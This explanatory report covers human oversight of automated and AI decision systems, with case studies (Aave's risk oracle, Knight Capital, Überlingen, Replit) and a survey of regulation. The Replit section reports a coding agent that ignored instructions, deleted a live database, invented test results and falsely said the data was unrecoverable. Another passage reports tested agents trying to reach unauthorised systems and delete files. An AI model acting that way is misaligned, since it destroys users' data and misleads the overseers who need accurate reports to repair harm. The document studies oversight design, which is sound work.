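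The 12% drop in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from a 35% drop to an 18% rise), and the trial was designed only to show that the rate was not much worse. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while cancers between screenings fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, or might never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis. It introduced the sorting and the marks together, so its results don't show which of them helped the radiologists find more cancers.

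The Swedish trial's results look better than those of the mammogram experiment with planted errors, probably because the trial measured the net effect of a good system in ordinary use. Radiologists may still have followed some of the system's errors, but the benefits outweighed them.

Hospitals can draw the line elsewhere. In another trial, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent it to the consensus discussion even if neither had flagged it. This keeps the human readings independent, at the price of saving no reading time. Software for diabetic eye disease has gone further in the other direction. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy patients with no specialist checking its results on the spot, according to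 *Augmentation or erosion?*

### How people supervise software agents

Unlike the radiologists, whose protocol fixed who read what, people who use coding agents mostly choose for themselves how closely to watch them, and their choices change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined usage records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

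Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work between one user message and the next.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in oversight, in which people stop approving each step, let the agent run, and step in when something looks wrong.

That reading is plausible, but the figures also have less flattering explanations. Users who approve each step can refuse a bad one, while those who have turned approvals off can only interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may be refusals in another form. Longer turns also leave more time to interrupt, and the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. People who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Nobody graded the interruptions, so the study doesn't show what share of the agent's errors people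 caught.

On the most complex tasks, the agent helped supervise its own work, stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

Anthropic also used a language model to classify the actions of agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions and that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, a million actions would include 8,000 irreversible ones. The share would be far higher for an agent that releases payments than for one that writes code, because a programmer can usually restore the previous version of the code.

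### What happens to skill

People who rarely intervene in an automated system may do it badly when they have to, as Bainbridge predicted in 1983. The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI that highlights possible growths helps doctors find more adenomas while it is on. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a randomised trial with 685 patients in which the AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

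Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced it. In the three months before the introduction, these doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

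Lost skill is only one of the other possible explanations. The doctors had not examined the same patients twice, and no comparable group of doctors went without AI over the same months. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies in all, and tired or hurried doctors find less. The result hardest to explain by lost skill alone comes from the 734 patients examined with AI in that period. The doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of them, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier. Since AI normally raises detection, something else probably changed as well, such as the mix of patients or the workload.

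The comparison within the second period also has a weakness, because the centres didn't randomly choose who was examined with AI. A more convincing study would randomly assign some doctors to work without AI for several months, then test all the doctors without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, from October 2026, still treats the Polish result as a signal from a single before-and-after study, which can't establish how large the loss is or how long it lasts.

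## Case reports of delegated risk decisions that went wrong

Case reports can show how one bad decision got past everyone who could have stopped it, because investigators reconstruct the failure step by step. Field data can't show this, although they can show whether human overrides help on average. But people write case reports only after something has gone wrong, so we can't learn from one how often the same system worked, or how often people would have failed if they had made the same decisions themselves.

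The best-documented case here is from Aave, a blockchain-based lending platform. Over about a year and a half, Aave moved much of its risk-setting from human specialists to software, with public proposals and votes. After the software made an expensive mistake in March 2026, two rival risk firms each published an account of it.

### How Aave lends

Aave lends cryptocurrency to anyone who deposits *collateral*, which is other cryptocurrency that secures the loan. It doesn't check who its borrowers are, so its main protection is that the collateral is worth more than the debt. It tracks this margin with a *health factor*:

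health factor = (value of the collateral × liquidation threshold) / debt.

The liquidation threshold is the share of the collateral's value that Aave counts toward the health factor. If the health factor falls below 1, anyone can repay some of the debt and take collateral worth the same amount plus a small bonus. Automated traders compete to carry out these *liquidations* within seconds.

Aave gets collateral prices from a *price oracle*, a program that supplies prices to the blockchain. Borrowers can borrow more than their collateral is worth if the oracle's price is too high, and liquidators can take collateral from borrowers whose loans are sound if the price is too low.

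The mistake in March involved wstETH, a token that represents ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, which its owner has committed to helping run the network in return for rewards. As the rewards build up, each wstETH becomes worth slightly more ether, and by March 2026 it was worth about 1.229 ether. Many people borrow ether against wstETH, and because the two prices move together, Aave lets them do so with collateral worth only slightly more than the loan.

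An attacker who found a way to inflate the exchange rate could borrow against value that didn't exist. Aave therefore caps the rate it will accept. The cap starts from an exchange rate stored earlier and grows at a fixed maximum speed:

cap = stored ratio × (1 + g × t).

Here g is the maximum yearly growth, and t is the time in years since the stored ratio's timestamp. Aave uses the lower of the actual exchange rate and the cap.

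### From votes to software

Holders of the AAVE token govern Aave. At first, specialists worked out most of the platform's limits and the token holders voted on each change. Chaos Labs, the main specialist firm, describes in *Introducing Aave's Chaos Labs Risk Oracles* how it prepared changes by hand before each vote, for a platform with thousands of settings across hundreds of markets.

On 1 November 2024, token holders approved BGD Labs' *Aave Generalized Risk Stewards (AGRS) activation*, which let Chaos Labs change eleven kinds of setting without a vote if each change stayed within set limits. Chaos Labs could double the cap on total borrowing of a currency, but it could change the share of collateral value that a user could borrow by only a quarter of a percentage point. It had to wait three days before changing the same setting again. BGD Labs, which developed much of Aave's software,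 would also review each change for the first month or two. The proposal also began a trial in which software set the interest rates for one currency in one market.

Software initially had less freedom than the specialists. In May 2025, Chaos Labs' *Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* limited each automated cap increase to 30%, compared with 100% for manual increases. It kept markets below $5 million under manual control because small markets react more sharply to changes in use and may need bigger adjustments.

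In July 2025, Chaos Labs' *Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* warned that the stored ratios behind the price cap were going stale. The cap on wstETH could grow by 9.68% a year while the real rate grew by only about 3%, so the gap widened until someone updated the stored ratio. An attacker could have inflated the rate by as much as 9% before reaching the cap. Monthly updates would keep the gap to about 0.7%. LlamaRisk, a second firm that reviewed risk for Aave, supported the plan. It noted that too tight a cap would undervalue people's collateral, but the only harm it mentioned was that they could borrow less.

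The last step was to apply the computed values automatically. Token holders approved Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *Chaos Risk Agents* in November 2025. Under this framework, small programs called agents take the values computed by Chaos Labs' software, check the size of each change and the time since the last one, and apply the change. Two security firms had audited the framework, and LlamaRisk again supported it.

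This was a fairly cautious way to delegate. Token holders had voted at each stage, and hard limits in separate code prevented the agents from making large changes. Before launching the price cap agent, the developers lowered its limit on changes to a stored ratio from 5% to 3%, though they also cut the waiting time from 14 days to 3.

### Two minutes in March

According to LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), the price cap agent received its authority on the morning of 10 March 2026 and made its first update about two hours later.

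| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:46 | The agent's first update lowers the price Aave uses for wstETH by about 2.85% |
| 11:46 to 11:48 | Liquidators carry out 47 liquidations |
| 13:13 | Chaos Labs confirms that it has paused all automated updates |
| 14:11 | Chaos Labs confirms that it has found the cause |
| 15:54 | People at Chaos Labs and BGD Labs correct the price by hand |

Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* explains the wrong price. The stored ratio was 1.1572 and more than a year old. Chaos Labs' software correctly calculated that the ratio should be 1.2282, the actual exchange rate seven days earlier, and that the timestamp should move to that day. But this required a 6.1% increase, and the hard limit allowed only 3% every three days, so the ratio rose to just 1.1919.

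The timestamp had no equivalent limit and moved all the way. Aave therefore treated 1.1919 as the exchange rate of a week earlier and added one week's permitted growth, about 0.17%:

cap = 1.1919 × 1.0017 ≈ 1.1939.

Aave used the cap, which was 2.85% below the actual rate of about 1.2289. Nearly all of the error comes from one division, 1.03/1.061 ≈ 0.97.

The old settings had been out of date but harmless to borrowers. Their ratio was too low, but their timestamp was so old that the growth allowance had lifted the cap well above the real rate. Raising the ratio by 3% and leaving the timestamp alone would have lifted the cap further. The calculation was correct, but a limit meant to guard against faulty updates made the update itself faulty. Without that limit, the ratio would have reached 1.2282 and the cap would have been about right.

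A stricter safeguard made this worse. Under the 5% limit in the original proposal, the same update would have produced a cap of about 1.217, only 1% too low. The designers had limited only one of two numbers that make sense only together. The limit could still be worth having, since it would stop a software fault or an intruder from doubling the stored ratio overnight.

The 2.85% gap was enough to expose a borrower with a thin margin to liquidation. Suppose a borrower had deposited 100 wstETH and owed 115 ether, with a liquidation threshold of 95%. At the real exchange rate, the collateral was worth 122.89 ether, and the health factor was 122.89 × 0.95/115, or about 1.015. At the capped rate, the health factor fell to 0.986. Because this was below 1, a liquidator could repay one ether of the debt and take wstETH that Aave valued at 1.01 ether, including a 1% bonus. The wstETH was actually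 worth about 1.04 ether.

LlamaRisk estimates that borrowers lost about $1.03 million when an oracle glitch on Aave triggered liquidations of their wstETH. Of this, $761,000 came from the wrong price and $267,000 from bonuses on liquidations that should never have happened. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reported that 34 accounts had lost a combined $26 million. Liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH, worth some $27.6 million, but they also paid off $26.6 million of the borrowers' debts.

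Chaos Labs emphasised, correctly, that the incident left Aave with no unpaid loans. But unpaid loans are a poor measure of the harm, because an oracle that undervalues collateral makes the lender safer at the borrowers' expense. A risk department that counted only unpaid loans would have found nothing unusual on 10 March.

The people overseeing the agent had the power to intervene, but they could not have done so in time to prevent the losses. LlamaRisk noticed the unusual liquidations within minutes, but all 47 were over in two minutes. The pause came almost an hour and a half later and could only prevent further damage.

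### An edge case or a missed test

In replies to questions under its *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for running the oracle but called the fault "a narrow edge case". The wstETH rate normally changes by only 0.06% to 0.08% a week, so an update wouldn't come near a 3% limit. The problem arose only because nobody had refreshed the stored ratio for over a year. Chaos Labs added that its systems had made thousands of updates without incident and that the price cap had worked reliably for about two years.

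The 3% limit also had to suit every token with a price cap, including some that grow much faster than wstETH. That explains why the limit was 3%, but not why the software sent a timestamp that didn't match the ratio.

LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, a response on the same forum, traces the fault to Chaos Labs' software, which should have accounted for a known, fixed limit. LlamaRisk says the fault was certain to occur under those conditions and easy to reproduce. Running the update on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed it, as would checking whether the new cap was above the current exchange rate.

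LlamaRisk's argument is stronger. The ratio was a year old when the agent launched, though ratios that old may be rare once an agent updates every month. Chaos Labs had proposed the agent largely because the ratios were stale, and had published a worked example using wstETH. The first update was therefore the most likely to hit the limit and the easiest to test in advance.

The thousands of earlier updates are also weak evidence of this agent's reliability, because they came from other agents changing other settings. This agent had made only one update, which was wrong. Even if all updates were alike, a single failure in 3,000 would be compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about one in 120,000 to one in 540.

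Another Chaos Labs system may have malfunctioned in February 2026. It was supposed to raise interest rates when most of the available ether was on loan, to encourage borrowers to repay. According to LlamaRisk, it instead lowered a key part of the rate and kept it below the published minimum for more than 125 hours.

LlamaRisk also complains that outsiders could see each update on the blockchain but couldn't inspect the software that produced it. It asked for the right to co-sign changes. Secrecy made errors in the software harder to find, but it doesn't fully explain why nobody anticipated this one, because the limit and the formula were public. LlamaRisk itself says that analysing the most extreme update the agent was permitted to make would have revealed the danger, yet it had reviewed and supported the proposals without publishing such an analysis. It also had a commercial interest in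 the dispute, since it later took over its competitor's work.

### Who paid

TokenLogic's *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) proposed refunding the borrowers about 513 ether from Aave's treasury, which token holders control. A firm that arranges transactions on the blockchain returned about 142 ether of the profits to Aave, and one of the traders returned almost 42 after negotiation. These recoveries, together with some fees, reduced the treasury's cost to about 317 ether, or roughly $650,000 at that day's price.

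None of the money that TokenLogic listed came from Chaos Labs. A forum member who supported the refund objected that if the treasury always pays, the firms it hires have no financial reason to test more carefully, and asked for the responsible firm to repay the treasury. Token holders had delegated authority to Chaos Labs and then to its software, but they still bore most of the financial consequences. The contract could have allocated these differently, but that is harder to arrange after a loss.

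### Back to manual control

Chaos Labs announced on 6 April 2026 that it was leaving Aave, according to Bankless' *Chaos Labs Announces Departure from Aave Labs* (2026). Neither side attributed the departure to the March failure. In *Chaos Labs Is Leaving Aave*, Chaos Labs said that it was losing money on the work, that other experienced contributors had left, and that a new version of the platform would add to the burden. It wanted at least $8 million a year and said Aave Labs, the company that develops the platform, had supported $5 million. Aave Labs replied that Chaos Labs had also asked to be the only risk firm, a request Aave Labs refused.

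Chaos Labs warned that "three years of continuous operation produce knowledge that doesn't transfer in a handoff". A departing contractor has reason to stress how hard it is to replace, but the claim fits Harry Collins's idea of relational tacit knowledge, which people could write down but haven't. Chaos Labs' published formulas would not have told its successor which warnings are usually false, so Aave still depended on the people who ran the calculations even after automating them.

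The automated updates stopped on 8 April. *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (LlamaRisk, 2026) reports that LlamaRisk and Aave Labs took over, and that both had to sign every change. The specialists' manual changes had already needed two signatures, but now every update did. A forum member asked what would happen if the two signers disagreed about an urgent change. LlamaRisk answered that it would make the recommendations and Aave Labs would review their technical safety, but did not say how a disagreement would be resolved.

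By June, LlamaRisk was proposing to automate again. In *Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE*, LlamaRisk complained that manual control took continuing work and depended on a few key people. It also admitted that token holders couldn't verify its manual calculations any more than they could verify Chaos Labs' software. The new system would record its settings and every change publicly, and the token holders would own the code on the blockchain.

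The proposal starts with a different kind of collateral, tokens that pay a fixed amount on a set date, much like bonds. The feature most relevant to the March failure is a limit on how far each update can lower the price that Aave uses. The proposal does not limit price rises, because only a fall can push a borrower into liquidation. In March, the hard limit applied to the stored ratio instead of the resulting price, and it held the ratio down when borrowers needed it to rise.

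Limiting price falls wouldn't fully solve the problem for wstETH. The cap has to be able to go below the reported exchange rate so that it can reject a rate an attacker has inflated. If collateral really loses value, an oracle that follows slowly also leaves lenders exposed. Chaos Labs had proposed a more direct fix, in which software would choose a timestamp to match whatever ratio the limit allowed. On the March figures, pairing the ratio of 1.1919 with a date about four and a half months earlier would have produced the right cap.

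As of August 2026, the new system was in place on Ethereum but still needed a vote to switch it on, according to LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* (2026). LlamaRisk published 13 rounds of manual changes that month. The price cap was to be added to the automated system later.

The record doesn't show whether people would have done better in March. A specialist updating the ratio by hand might have noticed that the new cap was below the current rate, or might have made the same mistake. Under manual control, the ratio had stayed unchanged for more than a year, with a cap loose enough to help an attacker. No attacker exploited it, so that failure caused no losses and nobody wrote a post-mortem.

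### Knight Capital, 2012

Aave's agent made one bad change, but the trading software at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, kept making bad trades for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight was preparing its software for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange would launch on 1 August 2012. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on.

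The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until the original was filled. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, without retesting the old function. As a result, when the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders, it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

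Before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the old function, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused those servers to run the old function too and increased the losses.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades ended up, but nothing connected it to the software that sent orders. The position-monitoring screen didn't display the limits either, so anyone watching had to remember them. Unlike Aave's limit, which worked as programmed and still contributed to a loss, Knight's had no effect on the trades because it depended on a person noticing the breach and knowing how to stop the software.

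Staff at Knight left the old code in place, failed to update the eighth server and then spread the fault to the other seven, though the case is sometimes described as a failure of machines that people should have controlled. People also could not have approved each order at roughly 1,500 trades a second. Human traders could not have lost money this way so quickly, but they also could not have handled Knight's normal business. The SEC's order gives no estimate of the smaller mistakes they would have made over the same years.

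### Überlingen, 2002

At Überlingen, in southern Germany, an automatic system gave the right advice and people didn't follow it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The units on the two planes communicate, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

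Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation reported in 2004 on a mid-air collision between a Tupolev and a Boeing. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late that they were on a collision course and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the automated collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's co-pilot said TCAS was instructing them to climb, but the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

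In the studies of bail judges and lenders, overruling a system helped when the person knew something the system didn't. The Tupolev's crew could reasonably think the controller knew something TCAS didn't, since he had radar and could see the whole area. But he didn't know what TCAS had told either crew. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled a visual collision warning and the main telephone line. A controller in Karlsruhe could see the danger but couldn't reach him by phone.

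TCAS advice also differs from a risk score because it is safe only if both crews respond in compatible ways. If the Boeing had ignored its instruction and stayed level, the Tupolev's descent might have taken it out of danger. The Tupolev crew's decision to follow the controller was dangerous because the Boeing crew followed TCAS. A pilot deciding whether to override TCAS must therefore consider, within a few seconds, what the other pilot will do.

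The investigators blamed the crew and the controller, but also found that the international rules and the TCAS operating manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. Airlines had installed a system that gave urgent orders, but had not clearly settled who had the authority to overrule them.

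The same kind of conflict had already arisen in January 2001, when the crew of a Japan Airlines jumbo jet followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. They narrowly missed another of the airline's planes, and the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller.

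Two incidents can't establish how often TCAS is right when a controller disagrees. Investigators study the flights where ignoring TCAS led to disaster or nearly did, and may never hear about a flight where the crew ignored a bad instruction and landed safely. The case for the new rule rests more on coordination, because even a fairly reliable system works better if each crew can count on the other to obey it.

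### Replit, 2025

The evidence on Replit is thinner because no official body investigated. Most of what is public comes from the customer, a software investor named Jason Lemkin, and from the company's response. In July 2025, Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had repeatedly told it not to make changes without permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it.

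The agent had been instructed to change nothing, but it still had the access it needed to delete the database. Unlike the software at Aave and Knight, which did what its code specified, a language-model agent may not follow its instructions, so putting a rule in them gives weaker protection than removing the access. Replit's chief executive apologised and said that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which puts the limit outside the agent's control.

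The agent's false report could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still restore. After a failure, a supervisor needs to know what happened and what can still be repaired, and Lemkin was getting that information from the agent that had caused the failure. A payments officer whose agent has just released a suspicious transfer should ask the receiving bank whether the money can still be frozen, whatever the agent says.

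Yan and colleagues mention that the agent had also invented data and test results before the deletion, and they use the case to argue that earlier incidents should prompt a supervisor to reconsider how much to delegate. The case became famous because of how it ended, and with hindsight the invented results look like a clear signal to revoke the agent's access. But many other users have presumably caught a coding agent inventing a test result, corrected it and carried on without losing anything, and a supervisor who revoked access every time would interrupt a lot of useful work. In Yan and colleagues' own data, knowing about earlier errors improved the prediction of later ones only modestly.

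## What laws and supervisors reserve for people

After the collision at Überlingen, aviation's rule-makers gave the automated collision-avoidance system priority over the human controller. Most legislation on automated decisions instead reserves some role for a person. Such rules are good evidence of what a society is unwilling to delegate, but they don't show that people make the reserved decisions well. France barred its courts from basing judgements of a person's conduct on a computer profile in 1978, long before researchers began testing human reviewers by planting errors for them to catch. Reviewers did poorly in those experiments.

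### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

The exceptions in Article 22 are broad. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards allows it. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. In practice, the article often allows a machine to make the first decision as long as a human handles any appeal.

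An appeal corrects only the errors that the affected person notices. If an agent holds an honest payment, the customer will phone the bank within the hour, but if it lets a payment go to a fraudster, the customer has nothing to contest until the money is gone. In the payments officer's example, the second error costs forty times as much as the first. Article 22 also protects only individuals, so the furniture maker, as a company, couldn't invoke it.

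The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company could have someone approve every automated decision and then argue that a human had made it. To prevent this, guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities count human involvement only if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule. A lender had turned down an applicant after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

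The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score and SCHUFA denied having decided anything. The Court set no percentage for "strongly", and it left a German court to determine whether national law permitted the practice. Still, if a bank's officer nearly always follows scores bought from a software firm, the bank can't assume that the officer's involvement takes the decision outside Article 22.

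The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including this rule, when it left the EU, but relaxed the rule in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act lets organisations automate most decisions that significantly affect people without relying on one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about the decision, let them contest it and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers promoted the Act largely as a boost to the economy, so the change reflects political priorities more than evidence about how well human reviewers perform.

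### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes beyond appeals. Article 14 covers *high-risk* systems, which include AI for hiring, judging whether a person is creditworthy, and pricing life and health insurance. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them have certain abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for a loan officer |
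|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and spot malfunctions | Knowing that the model has seen few self-employed applicants |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Noticing that they have just accepted twenty refusals in a row |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether "62" is a probability or a ranking |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Granting a loan that the system refused |
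| Interrupt the system safely | Stopping the scoring without losing the applications in progress |

A separate article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 reserves very few decisions for people. The clearest case is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt from this rule. For other high-risk systems, someone must be able to step in but does not have to approve each decision.

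The article also does not specify what share of errors an overseer should catch. The trial in Pakistan, with doctors trained in AI, showed that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Detecting financial fraud is not on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to the payments agent even after those dates.

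### Ability, authority and incentive

Bank supervisors have written much more about agents that move money. The Financial Stability Board proposed twelve sound practices in its June 2026 consultation. Under the tenth, human oversight is meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", so appointing a reviewer merely to satisfy a checklist would not count.

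The test is hard to pass, even for people with the authority to intervene. The people overseeing Aave's price cap agent had the authority to pause it but could not prevent losses that were complete within two minutes. Knight Capital's staff could turn off their servers but didn't understand the fault well enough to know which ones to turn off. A payments officer whose manager counts only cleared transfers has the authority to refuse a transfer but little incentive to do so.

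The Board suggests improving incentives with performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. It also wants banks to check whether their overseers are effective, for instance by investigating staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. This is sensible, but the approval rate shows very little when the agent is good. If the agent is wrong in 0.4% of cases and a careful officer catches half of those errors, the officer will override one decision in 500 on average, and has a 37% chance of overriding none in 500 payments. For weeks, the bank might be unable to tell from its records whether an officer is careful or reads nothing.

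The Board describes six forms of oversight. A bank can keep people in the loop, on the loop or in command, use other AI systems to alert its staff to problems, install a switch that halts or restricts the agent, or let customers appeal. For agents that carry out financial transactions, the Board suggests audit trails and restricted access to payment systems, with a person passing on the final instruction. Firms and individuals stay accountable no matter how much of the monitoring is automated.

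People can approve the rules an agent proposes instead of each action those rules trigger. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes one of the Board's case studies, in which a large bank uses an agent to propose fraud-detection rules for systems that watch more than 80 million signals a day. Analysts approve every new rule before it takes effect, but not each blocked payment. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year were over 20% lower than a year earlier. The bank didn't run the agent without the approvals for comparison, so the fall in losses doesn't show that the analysts improved the rules. But approving a rule takes one decision, while approving its effects could take thousands. Approving rules also gives people a say in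 how much inconvenience customers will put up with.

GFMA (2026), a lobby group for large financial firms, asked the Board to avoid wording that could require human oversight in every case. It argued that for low-risk uses, automated alerts and independent testing may work better than manual steps that add nothing. The disagreement was mostly about emphasis, because the consultation had already tied oversight to the risk of each use. GFMA also wanted to keep clear accountability at the level of the firm, but it left out the accountability of individuals, which the Board had included and which matters more to the people who would have to answer for an agent.

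Shankar S, a governance adviser, objects in *Response to Consultation* that many of the Board's examples rely on the system itself, or on another AI, to call in the human overseer. For example, a chatbot passes a case to a person when its confidence is low or when software detects that the customer is frustrated. A system that is confidently wrong will trigger neither handover, and some models in Kelly and colleagues' tests rarely expressed doubt when they were wrong. Shankar S proposes that banks check whether the trigger for human attention, the information the overseer sees and the means of stopping the system are each independent of that system. If they aren't, the bank should treat the arrangement as part of the system rather than as a check on it.

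The final version of October 2026 kept human oversight as the tenth practice, according to DIGIT, and added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. In one of its cases, a life insurer tested its agents before relying on them. Testers could manipulate the agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

### Where supervisors draw the line

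In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave in June as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) doubted that firms could realistically keep a human in the loop for everything an agent does. She added that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that more sophisticated accountability frameworks may be needed.

A rough calculation supports her. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal. If it took 200 steps to investigate one transfer, and an officer spent eight seconds approving each, as people did in Yan's experiment, the approvals would take about 27 minutes, which is longer than the 20 minutes the officer in the invented case had until the payments closed.

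Banks and insurers had made the same point at three Bank of England roundtables in late 2025, according to a summary the Bank published in February 2026. Participants said that agents were making the idea of a human in the loop harder to apply, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to AI. These firms would bear the cost of new rules, so their view on the need for them is less persuasive than their description of the practical problem.

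Reserving the right to shut down an automated system for a person doesn't make shutting it down safe. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members of the consortium, a joint group of officials, firms and academics, asked whether a switch that shuts down a faulty system might also block payments across the financial system.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, and to set checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's actions. Suitable triggers for approval include high-stakes actions, unusual behaviour and actions that are hard to reverse, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. The framework also warns about automation bias and recommends checking regularly that the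 approvals still work.

In its 2024 circular on generative AI and consumers, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority expects banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of any customer-facing use. The board and senior management stay accountable throughout. This approach treats human approval partly as a way to gather evidence about a new system, so a bank can relax that approval once it has enough evidence.

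The table applies these rules to the invented €240,000 transfer.

| Rule | What it reserves for people | Binding? | Does it cover the transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Intervention on request in significant decisions about individuals | Yes | No, because the customer is a company |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to override or stop high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 for listed uses | No, because fraud detection isn't on the list |
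| Financial Stability Board | Approval of agents' transactions above a chosen value | No | Yes, if the bank sets the value below €240,000 |
| Singapore's framework | Approval of high-stakes, unusual or irreversible actions | No | Yes, for releasing the money but probably not for holding it |
| Hong Kong's circular | Control over early customer-facing uses of generative AI | Expected of banks there | Only if such a system deals with the customer |

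Neither of the EU laws covers the bank transfer. Their rules depend on whom a decision affects, and they protect people applying for loans or jobs. The guidance for agents is instead based on the size of an action and whether anyone can undo it. An agent that wrongly refuses someone a €500 loan may therefore get more legal attention than one that sends €250,000 to a criminal, although the bank has a much stronger financial reason to prevent the second mistake.

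### Why accountability does not move with the task

Almost all these rules, binding or not, assume that some person or firm remains answerable. Software has nothing to lose, so if a bank handed accountability to an agent along with the task, a customer who lost money would in effect have nobody to hold to account. This argument applies even if the agent decides as well as a person would.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this can happen even if nobody intends it. We normally blame people for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it. With an ordinary machine, we usually blame the manufacturer if the machine was faulty, or the operator if someone misused it. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither could predict. Matthias concluded that nobody then has enough control to deserve blame, and that societies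 must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

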